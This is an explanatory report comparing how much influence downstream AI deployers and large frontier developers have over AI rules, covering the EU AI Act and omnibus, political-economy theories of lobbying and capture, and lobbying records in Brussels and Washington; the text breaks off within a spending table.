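# How much influence downstream AI deployers have on frontier AI rules, compared with large developers

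## Who drafts frontier AI rules and whom they affect

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have been writing rules for the companies that train these models. The rules directly bind a handful of developers, but they also affect many thousands of firms that buy access to a model and build products on it, or that use those products at work.

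Most lawmakers define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a mid-2026 comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how much the threshold varies. The EU AI Act places basic duties on makers of general-purpose models from 10²³ FLOP and its heaviest duties on those from 10²⁵, which EU officials can also apply to smaller models by designating them. California's S.B. 53 starts at 10²⁶ and, like New York's law, applies in full only to developers above a revenue threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cover several times as many models. The EU Act also has a test that changes as the technology advances, under which a model has "high-impact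 capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

### Four types of firm

The firms that these rules affect can be grouped by size and by whether they train general-purpose models or build on and use models that others have trained.

Large developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train frontier models and earn enough to employ their own policy staff. Small developers, such as the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha in 2023, also train general-purpose models, but on a far smaller scale. Downstream deployers build products on another company's model or use such products in their work. Some, like the aircraft maker Airbus, are very large, but most are small.

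Nobody has a good count of downstream deployers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that thousands of firms and people modify other companies' models, ranging from individuals and academics to multinationals. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. These figures are old, and the paper leaves out firms that use a model without modifying it, so the whole group must be a good deal larger.

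Small firms and deployers can want opposite things, though policy debate often treats them as the same group. Suppose a government wins lighter duties for model makers and says it acted for start-ups. A small developer gains, but a start-up that buys its model from a supplier may gain nothing, and it loses if the abandoned duties included documentation it needed from that supplier. It is also a mistake to treat every deployer's success as a small firm's success. If Airbus gets a clause changed, the deployer that succeeded has lawyers, a public-affairs office and access to ministers.

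Official categories do not always separate AI developers from deployers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to add definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps". Both definitions are based on size, so a start-up that trains a model and a start-up that rents one can fall into the same category.

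Some companies are both developers and deployers. Microsoft trains its own models and also sells Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT model. Its interests depend on whether a rule applies to developers or deployers.

### What the EU AI Act calls them

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page depend on the difference between a model (GPT) and the system people use (ChatGPT). A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider is the provider of a system that integrates a model, whether it made the model itself or got it from someone else. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

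The legal term "deployer" is therefore narrower than the everyday word. It covers a hospital that uses an AI app, but not the start-up that built the app on another company's model, which is a downstream provider.

| Type of firm | Example | Usual role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | OpenAI | Provider of a general-purpose model; also downstream provider when it puts the model into its own product |
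| Small developer | Mistral in 2023 | The same roles, usually with lighter duties for less capable models |
| Large downstream deployer | Airbus | Downstream provider if it builds a system, deployer if it uses one |
| Small downstream deployer | A start-up or a clinic | The same as for the large deployer |

The top row can mislead readers of participation records because OpenAI meets the legal definition of a downstream provider. A list of "downstream providers" at a workshop can therefore include the largest developers.

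A firm's role can also change. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. High-risk uses are those in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A firm can also become the provider of a model by modifying it heavily. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) cites a threshold of one third of the original training compute.

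### Where the text is written

Rules on frontier AI come out of at least six kinds of venue, and a firm's chance of taking part differs in each.

Elected politicians and governments control bills and amendments. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, amend it. In the United States, legislators introduce bills, and governors can bargain over changes before signing. Firms try to influence the text from outside, through meetings, letters, hearings and suggested wording. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper from the omnibus negotiation, collects comments and drafting suggestions from 21 member states on one compromise text. A company that wants its wording in such a paper has to persuade a government to propose it.

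Trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, settle the final text of most contested EU laws, and firms have no seat in them. The public votes that follow may change nothing. The position that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on the omnibus on 16 June matched the final act because its negotiators had already agreed the text with the Council. Negotiating documents do reach outsiders, however. The negotiators' working table, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets the three institutions' versions beside a draft agreement over 228 pages, and the Bavarian business association vbw has a copy on its website. That copy is dated 8 May and labelled "Version for finalization", so it is little evidence of who saw the text while negotiators were still bargaining. A small firm outside any association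 would have been less likely to see even that version.

Codes of practice add detail to broadly worded duties. For the code on general-purpose models, Article 56 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite all providers of these models to take part in the drafting, while downstream providers, civil society and academics may support the process. This wording gives model makers a stronger role than their customers. For a later code, on marking AI-generated content, the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) invited providers of generative systems directly and deployers through their associations, though it also allowed for "other relevant organisations".

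Technical standards turn legal requirements into engineering instructions. European standardisation organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to comply. Committees of experts do the drafting, and employers usually pay for their experts' time. A 20-person company can in principle attend the meetings, but it would have to give up part of an engineer's time for a year or more.

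Agency rulemaking has the lowest formal barrier to participation. US federal agencies must generally publish proposed rules and accept written comments from anyone, with exceptions that include some national security and foreign affairs matters. In the EU, the Commission issues guidelines and secondary legislation, usually after consulting. The omnibus guarantees that Parliament and Council receive drafts of secondary legislation at the same time as national experts, while firms depend on the Commission to open a consultation.

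Twenty leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. CSIS thinks the text probably came out of negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. A firm that trains no frontier models has no commitment to make, so it has no obvious reason to join the negotiations.

CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave input on all the frameworks it compared. It attributes this to the concentration of the industry. The think tank relied on its knowledge of the field rather than a count of meetings, but the structure of the venues makes the overlap plausible.

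### How a rule on developers reaches a small firm

A company of 20 people in Lyon might sell hospitals a tool that reads a patient's symptoms and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them, using a model rented from a large developer. In EU terms, the company would be a downstream provider and the hospital a deployer. The tool would probably be high-risk on two grounds, because it is a medical device and because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. If both grounds apply, the company would follow the assessment procedure in the medical device rules under the omnibus.

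A rule addressed to the developer can affect this company in five ways. The most obvious is a higher price, because the developer tries to recover from customers what it spends on evaluations, security and paperwork. In a hypothetical case, a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million that spends $5 million on compliance would have to raise prices by 1% to pass on all of it. If the Lyon company paid €60,000 a year for its model, it would pay €600 more. A developer with revenue in the tens of billions would need to raise prices by less than 0.1% to cover the same cost. Real compliance costs could be much higher, but when a rule applies only to very large companies, they can spread its fixed costs over very large sales.

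Contract terms could hurt more. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. A supplier may decide that the medical market is not worth the trouble. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their inputs from high-risk systems if the duty to share looks uncertain or excessive. The Act already exempts the maker of an ordinary AI system from helping a firm that turns it to high-risk use, if the maker clearly ruled out such use, but the paragraph on written agreements has no similar exemption. Schnurr wants suppliers to be able to exclude high-risk use there too, unless they marketed the product for that use or knowingly accepted it. If its supplier added such an exclusion to the terms of use,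 the Lyon company might have to find another model. The research centre behind the paper acknowledges support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

Deployers can also get access to a model late, or lose it. Williams and colleagues point out that developers may restrict a model too much if rules hold them responsible for what customers do with it. Governments can cut off access directly. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If the triage tool had run on Fable, most members of a French team would have lost access to the model behind their own product.

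Under the omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before its rules start to apply is exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. A company that loses its model supplier because of a rule aimed at somebody else could therefore lose its exemption too.

The fourth route, information, can work in the company's favour. *Annex XII* of the AI Act sets out the minimum that a model's maker must tell firms that integrate it. According to the law firm Steptoe (2024), the documentation must let these firms understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties, though certain open-source models are exempt. If the developer breaks these rules, the Lyon company can also complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose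 AI models* (2026), but a 20-person company may be reluctant to report a supplier it depends on.

Less information also reaches firms further down the supply chain. If the company rents its model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the model's maker. Schnurr proposes that each firm should ask its direct supplier for information, and that supplier should ask the next one up. The company would then not have to find every upstream supplier, but it would depend on how hard the cloud service presses for details such as error rates, which suppliers may regard as commercially sensitive.

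Duties can also move down the chain. When a firm turns an ordinary general-purpose system into a high-risk one, Article 25 makes that firm the provider of that particular system in place of the original maker. The Lyon company has the same duties because it built its own system. It has to manage risks, check data, keep records, show that the tool is accurate and monitor it after sale. The omnibus eased this slightly by extending a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all SMEs. It also specified what the original maker must provide to a firm that takes over its role, including information about known limitations and failure modes.

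The five routes give the company mixed interests. A lighter rule on the developer may keep the price down and the model available, but it may also leave the company to find the model's weaknesses by itself. Williams and colleagues consider the same choice from the regulator's side. Upstream developers generally have the resources to reduce risks but cannot foresee every modification, while downstream firms know their own changes but often cannot see inside the model. They expect rules on upstream developers to be necessary, and would place duties on downstream firms only where those firms could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. A small deployer could reasonably welcome or fear that division, depending on its supplier, so its preferences cannot simply be inferred from the developer's.

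### Access, preference attainment and influence

People asking who shaped a rule can easily confuse access, preference attainment and influence. Access is contact with the people who draft the rule, such as a meeting, a workshop or an early look at the text. Preference attainment is how closely the final rule matches what a firm asked for, whatever the cause. Influence is a change in the rule that would not have happened without the firm.

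Suppose the Lyon company had asked for a 24-month delay to the Act's duties on listed high-risk uses. The omnibus delayed them by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the company would have got two-thirds of what it wanted. If the delay would have been 16 months without the company's letter, its influence was zero, and if it would have been 12 months, its influence was four months. Its preference attainment would be the same in both cases.

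The omnibus attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. The official text is not enough to establish whether those reasons fully explain the delay or whether firms also helped turn a practical problem into a political one.

Access is an equally unreliable measure of influence. A developer can attend ten meetings and change nothing, while a deployer that attends none may benefit because a minister worries about local industry. A firm that wanted no rule but got a harsh clause softened has influenced the rule, even though its preference attainment is low.

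Meeting registers record firms' access to policymakers, and comparing consultation responses with the final law measures preference attainment, or how closely the law matches what firms wanted. Only evidence of influence can show how far downstream firms shape frontier AI rules, but influence is the hardest of the three to observe because nobody can rerun a negotiation with one participant missing. To get closer to it, a researcher has to follow a particular clause through its drafts, find out who asked for the change and when, and check who else wanted it.

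## What political-economy theories predict

Political economy studies how economic interests and political decisions affect each other. Most of its theories about regulation suggest that large developers will shape frontier AI rules more than the firms that buy their models. The theories differ on why, and some also predict conditions in which the developers will lose.

### The collective-action problem

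*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that people with a common interest may not organise to pursue it, although social scientists had tended to assume they would. When a group wins a tax cut or a softer rule, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to win it. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the campaigning to others. Economists call this free-riding, and if enough members do it, nobody campaigns even though they would all gain.

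Suppose a change to an AI rule would be worth €10,000 to each of 10,000 downstream deployers, or €100 million in total, and a campaign to win it would cost €1 million. If they all contributed equally, each would pay €100. But a deployer that keeps its €100 still gets the €10,000 if the others succeed, and its €100 is too small to affect whether the campaign happens. No deployer would pay the whole €1 million to gain €10,000. Suppose also that one developer would lose €30 million from the same change. It can pay for a €1 million campaign against the change by itself and still be €29 million better off if it wins. So only the developer campaigns, even though the deployers together have more than three times as much at stake.

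A campaign may fail, but it is still worth funding for the developer if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3.3 percentage points, because 3.3% of €30 million is roughly €1 million. A single deployer would lose money even if the campaign were certain to succeed.

In Olson's algebra, one member of a group will pay the whole cost of a benefit when F is greater than C/V, where F is that member's fraction of the gain, C is the cost and V is the benefit's value to the whole group. In the example, C/V is 1% and each deployer's fraction is 0.01%, a hundred times too small.

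The result changes if the members differ in size. If one of the 10,000 deployers were as big as Airbus and stood to get 3% of the gain, or €3 million, it could pay for the campaign alone and keep €2 million. The other 9,999 would share €97 million, about €9,700 each, without paying anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. His dictionary entry on *collective action* (2008) gives military alliances and cartels as examples. His theory predicts that large deployers will lead any campaign by deployers. It also predicts that small deployers may stay silent because somebody else is already paying, so their absence from a meeting does not prove that the outcome went against them.

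Small firms can rely only partly on a large deployer's lobbying. The large deployer will stop spending when another euro of lobbying brings it less than one euro. If it receives 3% of the group's gains, it stops when another euro brings the whole group less than about €33, although the group would gain from spending much more. The large firm also chooses what to ask for. Olson's argument assumes that all members want the same thing, but an aircraft maker might campaign for an exemption for industrial machinery, which would do nothing for the maker of a medical app.

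The theory is well known, but by the early 2000s statistical studies had largely failed to confirm its prediction that companies in concentrated industries are more active in politics. Deployers also have mixed interests, so they may fail to campaign because they have no common position to fund, which is a simpler explanation than free-riding.

### What industries want from the state

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They want subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that affect substitute or complementary products, and help with fixing prices. In return, politicians want votes and resources such as donations and people to run campaigns.

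An established industry often prefers limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The closest equivalent for frontier AI would be a licence required to train or sell a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system based on aircraft certification, lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among its public supporters. Stigler's theory would explain their support as self-interest, but they may also believe that the technology is dangerous. Their general statements fit both explanations, so their positions on details, such as who should need a licence, would be more informative.

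Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement. An AI model and an app built on it are also complements. By this logic, a developer should want light rules for its customers, because customers who face heavy rules buy less. But if somebody has to carry a duty, the developer would rather its customers carried it. Developers and deployers should therefore campaign together over how much to regulate and against each other over who must comply. This prediction is less clear for companies such as Microsoft, which both develop and deploy models.

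Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, while railways wanted to restrict them, especially on short routes where trucks competed best. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only about a quarter, and road quality had no statistically significant effect.

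Farmers used trucks but did not make them, so their position resembled that of AI deployers. Stigler's study suggests that a large, scattered group of users can get favourable rules for a technology it depends on. However, he measured preference attainment by comparing groups' interests with the resulting rules, and did not trace how farmers or railways changed any state's law.

Stigler took from Olson the idea that small groups of producers organise more easily than the public (ProMarket, 2021). But he called it only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can invest more in campaigns for legislation. In his tests on occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. Another ProMarket essay praises Stigler's article but lists overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses.

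### Lobbying as free staff work

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that two common views of lobbying, as buying votes or changing minds, don't explain what lobbyists usually do. Lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them and so don't need persuading. The payments also look too small to buy much. Hall and Deardorff cite a study in which US farm groups appeared to win votes by increasing their donations by only $180 during one farm bill and $130 during another.

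Their own explanation is that legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can give a friendly legislator policy analysis, news about what other politicians are planning, and help with work such as drafting. This help lets the legislator do more about the opinions they already hold, without changing them.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 working hours a week and plans to spend ten of them on an AI bill. If a lobbyist supplies a finished speech that saves five hours, the office may spend most of them on pensions. The lobbyist gets more from help that requires the office to work too. For example, the lobbyist might suggest an amendment and offer to work with one of the legislator's assistants to draft it and find supporters. The assistant then drops other work, and the office spends more of its own time on the AI bill. Hall and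 Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which a donor adds to what the recipient spends.

This kind of help favours large developers. They can pay people to write amendments, and they employ engineers who know how the models work. A deployer with 20 employees may know better than any developer how a rule would affect a hospital, but it probably has nobody free to turn that knowledge into legal wording. The theory was written for the US Congress, but it may fit the European Parliament even better, because members there have smaller personal staffs.

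Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will welcome groups with no votes or donations to offer, as long as the groups share the legislators' aims and bring useful information. An association of small deployers with one good analyst could therefore have more influence than one would expect from its budget. Hall and Miler apply the same idea to legislators who challenge a government agency's decisions, which is demanding work that lobbyists can support. If this also happens in Europe, a member of the European Parliament who wants to contest a draft code of practice might rely on help from developers or deployers.

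The theory also implies that influence is harder to measure. If a developer drafts an amendment for a legislator who would have proposed something similar anyway, the similarity between the draft and the amendment overstates the developer's influence. The developer has changed the result only if its help made the amendment different or more likely to pass.

### Governments that fear losing investment

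The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that a company can influence a government without lobbying it. In a market economy, private firms decide where to invest and how many people to employ, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Governments cannot order firms to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. Ministers may drop a proposal because they expect firms to react badly, even if no firm has complained. Political scientists call this influence structural power.

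A firm's influence over regulators depends on whether it can do without their market. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the 2008 bank rescues in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). They found that the largest US banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the American market. In Britain, HSBC earned most of its revenue abroad and defeated the government's preferred plan, under which the whole industry would have taken new capital.

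Structural power can favour either AI developers or their customers. A US developer might threaten to delay a model's release in Europe, which would worry governments that want their firms to have the best tools. But Airbus employs far more people in Europe than OpenAI does, so a minister may fear Airbus's complaints more. France and Germany also have reasons to protect small developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha if they see these firms as future sources of national investment. A 20-person deployer has almost no structural power by itself, but ministers may worry about thousands of such firms together.

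Culpepper's earlier book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), examined takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and had little to gain from opposing them. These advantages weakened when an issue became prominent. Olson had argued similarly in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a small group is powerful on its own industry's affairs because nobody else has organised, but weaker on questions that divide a whole country, where it meets opponents such as trade unions.

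For AI, this suggests that developers will have the most influence over technical standards and the details of codes, and less in public fights over bills. Small deployers may not benefit from the publicity, however, because public anger about AI could produce a rule that burdens developers and deployers alike.

### Rules that hurt competitors more

Companies sometimes ask for stricter regulation of their own industry. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how this can be profitable. A company can gain from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors have to charge more or sell less, so the market price rises.

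A large developer could profit from a safety rule without driving a smaller developer out of business. For example, the rule might add €1 to the large developer's cost of serving a customer and €5 to the smaller developer's. If the market price rose by €3, the large developer would earn €2 more on each customer it kept.

A company that wants a rule for commercial reasons can benefit from allies who support it for moral ones. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same bans because legal sellers couldn't compete with them that day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

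In one AI version of the story, safety campaigners are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. This shows how an alliance could work, but agreement between the two groups is not evidence that the developers have a hidden motive. Companies can also form this kind of alliance against regulation. A large developer that wants lighter rules for itself may talk mainly about start-ups' problems, putting the start-ups in the Baptists' role.

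Raising competitors' costs is easiest when compliance costs about the same for every firm. A cost of €300,000 would take 6% of the revenue of a firm with €5 million in annual revenue, but only 0.0006% for a firm with €50 billion. The large firm would have to pay €3 billion to lose the same share of its revenue. If the small firm normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the €300,000 would take 60% of a year's profit.

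The €300,000 figure comes from advocates of lighter rules. DigitalEurope, a digital industry trade association, published it in a *Joint statement* (2023) during the last weeks of negotiation on the EU AI Act. More than 30 association leaders signed the statement. They wrote that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for a single AI product, and attributed this to the European Commission's own data. They also asked governments to limit the rules on foundation models, an older term for general-purpose models, to transparency requirements.

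That request would mainly have helped the companies that make models, although the cost the signatories cited would fall on a firm that sells an AI product. The signatories also asked for less overlap with existing laws on products such as medical devices, which would have helped those firms more directly. They also wanted companies to be able to divide responsibilities among themselves, but a small deployer might do badly under that arrangement because it would have to negotiate with a much larger supplier.

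The point about fixed costs does not depend on this figure. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that the high compliance costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman does not conclude that such rules are bad overall, since they may make banking safer. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) similarly worry that AI developers will lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power that new companies find hard to meet. They also report that Google, Microsoft and others wanted the EU to regulate downstream providers instead of model makers, which would have moved the costs to their customers.

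**Laws that exempt small firms.** This argument is weaker for laws with a revenue threshold, such as California's S.B. 53 and New York's law, because a small competitor avoids most or all of the cost. In the earlier example, the large developer would still pay €1 more per customer, but the small one would pay nothing extra and could keep its price the same. The large developer would then lose from the rule.

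If large developers mainly want to hurt smaller competitors, they should oppose these exemptions or try to narrow them. If they don't fight the exemptions, they probably support the law for some other reason. They might believe in the rule or prefer it to something worse. They might also think the exempt firms are too small to matter and agree to exempt them to avoid their opposition.

Exempt firms can still be worse off. A developer that grows past the threshold has to pay the full cost of compliance while its competitors are still much larger. Business customers may also demand the same safety documents from every supplier, including exempt ones. Most small deployers do not compete with frontier developers, so an exemption for small developers benefits them only indirectly.

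The fixed-cost argument fits the EU's high-risk duties better than it fits laws about frontier models, because the high-risk duties also apply to small firms. A small medical software company is much more likely to face a cost like the €300,000 in the example under those duties.

### Why large developers may lose

Political scientist James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) classifies policies by whether their costs and benefits go to a few people or to many. This classification can be used to predict when a small, rich industry will fail to get what it wants.

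In what Wilson called client politics, a policy benefits a small group and spreads its costs across many people, so the beneficiaries organise and those bearing the costs hardly notice. In what he called entrepreneurial politics, a small group bears the costs and many people benefit. That group has a strong reason to fight the policy, which usually passes only if a political entrepreneur, such as a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, mobilises the public. The US car-safety laws of the 1960s are a standard example, with Ralph Nader as the campaigner. If costs and benefits both go to small groups, those groups fight each other, and if both are spread widely, politicians follow general public opinion.

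Most frontier AI laws fit Wilson's entrepreneurial type, in which a few developers pay and the public benefits from fewer accidents. The developers should fight hard and often succeed, but a determined politician or a disaster can defeat them. *Certified Safe* gives an example from medicine. In 1937, a US company sold a liquid drug without testing whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Many in Congress had long supported a drug-safety law, but Congress passed one only after the deaths, in 1938. The law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

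Deployers' position in Wilson's scheme depends on the AI rule. If legislators move a duty from five developers to thousands of deployers, a few firms benefit and many each take on a small burden, so the developers should have the advantage. If legislators make developers give documentation to their customers, a few firms bear the burden and thousands benefit, so the deployers will need a political champion. If they get one, the champion may be more responsible for the result than they are.

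#### The appeal of small business

Politicians may help small firms even when those firms have not organised. Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. His evidence was the oil import quotas that the US government gave refineries in 1959. The smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

He also thought that a political party might represent an industry with very many members, such as farming. The party would do the organising in exchange for votes, so free-riding would matter less. AI deployers are numerous and exist in almost every constituency, but few people are likely to vote based on their interests as AI deployers, as farmers do with farming. Politicians who want to help "start-ups" may also listen mainly to start-ups that train models.

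#### Associations

Many large groups do organise despite free-riding. Olson explained this with selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributes. US farm organisations got most of their members through farm cooperatives and insurance companies, which deducted the membership fee from payments they owed farmers. Professional associations offer their members journals, insurance and referrals. People join for these services, and the association can use some of their fees for lobbying.

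This could solve the problem in the earlier example. If 10,000 deployers each paid their association €500 a year for legal advice and training, it would collect €5 million. It could spend €1 million of that on the AI campaign without asking for donations, and no company would have to believe that its own fee would change the law.

Olson expected this kind of organisation to take a long time and need skilful leaders, and he thought established groups usually have better access to selective incentives than new ones. Many AI deployers already belong to associations of hospitals, banks or machine builders, so they do not have to build new organisations. Those associations are more likely to defend their industry's interests than those of small firms in general. Some digital associations also include developers, whose priorities can differ from those of deployers.

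The large number of deployers might even help a government that wants to regulate. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, expect the market for AI applications to be less concentrated than the market for models. They argue that deployers who obey the law will want it enforced against their competitors, so not all deployers will push for weak enforcement. They also think deployers clearly benefit from regulation of developers, because it gives deployers safer products and lets them share liability. They infer these preferences from incentives, not from a survey of deployers. A deployer that cares more about price or access to the newest model could disagree.

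### How to prove capture

A firm can influence a rule without capturing the regulator. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on Stigler's article, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although people now associate the idea with him. In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to make the term more precise by defining it as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action.

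Anyone who claims that capture has happened therefore has to show three things. The first is what the public interest required, in an account that others can challenge. The second is that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. The third is that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A developer might persuade officials to remove a duty to document certain tests, and meeting records and drafts might prove that the developer caused the change. The change would not count as capture if independent experts had already concluded that the tests were useless, because it may have served the public. The case for capture would be much stronger if the tests helped hospitals avoid dangerous errors. The same standard applies to deployers, who could also win a change that helps them and harms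 the public.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. In strong capture, the industry distorts regulation so badly that the public would be better off with no regulation or a different regulator. In weak capture, the industry makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from it. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens the rules it faces, whereas Stigler was more concerned with industries that use rules to keep out competitors. Evidence that frontier AI developers wanted weaker rules would therefore count against Stigler's version of the theory but could still support a claim of corrosive capture.

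### Predictions that evidence can check

Several of these theories make conflicting predictions that researchers can check, but some observations fit more than one theory. For example, Olson's theory and Hall and Deardorff's both predict frequent meetings between developers and officials. A developer's position on exemptions is more useful evidence, because a developer trying to raise rivals' costs would be expected to oppose exemptions, while one with a sincere interest in safety at the frontier would not.

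| What to check | Prediction that favours large developers | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and workshops | Olson: developers attend most often, and large firms lead among deployers | Olson on selective incentives: associations give small deployers regular access |
| Consultation responses | Olson: few small deployers respond by themselves | Associations respond for them and make requests that differ from developers' requests |
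| Amendments and drafting | Hall and Deardorff: developers supply wording to legislators who already agree with them | Hall and Deardorff: groups with little money also succeed if they supply useful analysis |
| Who has to comply | Wilson's client politics: duties move from developers to their customers | Wilson's entrepreneurial politics: developers keep the duties when a politician mobilises the public |
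| Exemptions for small firms | Salop and Scheffman: large developers oppose them | Stigler on small firms: politicians grant them even without a strong campaign |
| Public attention | Culpepper: developers win more often on technical details that voters ignore | Culpepper: developers win less often once an issue becomes prominent |
| Investment and jobs | Lindblom: governments make concessions to developers before anyone asks | Lindblom's argument applied to deployers: governments do the same for large employers such as Airbus |

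## Lobbying records, interviews and news reports

Olson's theory predicts that large developers will meet officials more often than the firms that buy their models. Meeting registers, spending disclosures and committee lists allow a rough check of this prediction. They show fairly well who had access but rarely separate developers from deployers.

### Meetings in Brussels

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) counted the meetings on the AI Act that EU politicians and officials held in 2023. Corporate interests had 66% of the meetings with members of the European Parliament and 86% of those with senior Commission officials. The share in Parliament had been 56% in 2019–2022, according to an article in Social Europe, which also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day.

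The 86% figure, which the group published in November 2023, may be too high for the year as a whole. An interviewee in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) later put companies' share of the Commission's registered high-level meetings that year at 77%. By either figure, companies had most of the meetings.

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an earlier report for Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the organisation as working to expose and challenge corporate influence on EU policy. That aim is a reason for caution about its claims on companies' motives, but readers can check its meeting counts against public registers.

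The category "corporate" is a bigger problem for comparing developers with deployers than Corporate Europe Observatory's politics. It counts a meeting with Airbus the same as a meeting with Google. The group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in the summer of 2023, so the total includes small developers too. If 86 of 100 meetings with officials were with companies, large developers might have had 70 of them or only 20.

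Counts for named companies are more useful. An NGO analysis on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that Meta had met members of three right-wing and far-right groups 38 times during the current Parliament, while in the previous one it had met a far-right member only once. The digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, was a priority in the recent meetings. A company with 20 employees would struggle to arrange that many meetings.

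### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent the most of any large technology company in July–September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the exact figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's filings. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* repeats the Financial Times's totals for the first half of the year, and the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026) gives a first-quarter figure for Meta. Where figures for Google and Microsoft are missing, the table uses their usual quarterly spending, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

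| Company | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million in the first quarter alone | $5.9 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Usually over $3 million a quarter |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Usually at least $2 million a quarter |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
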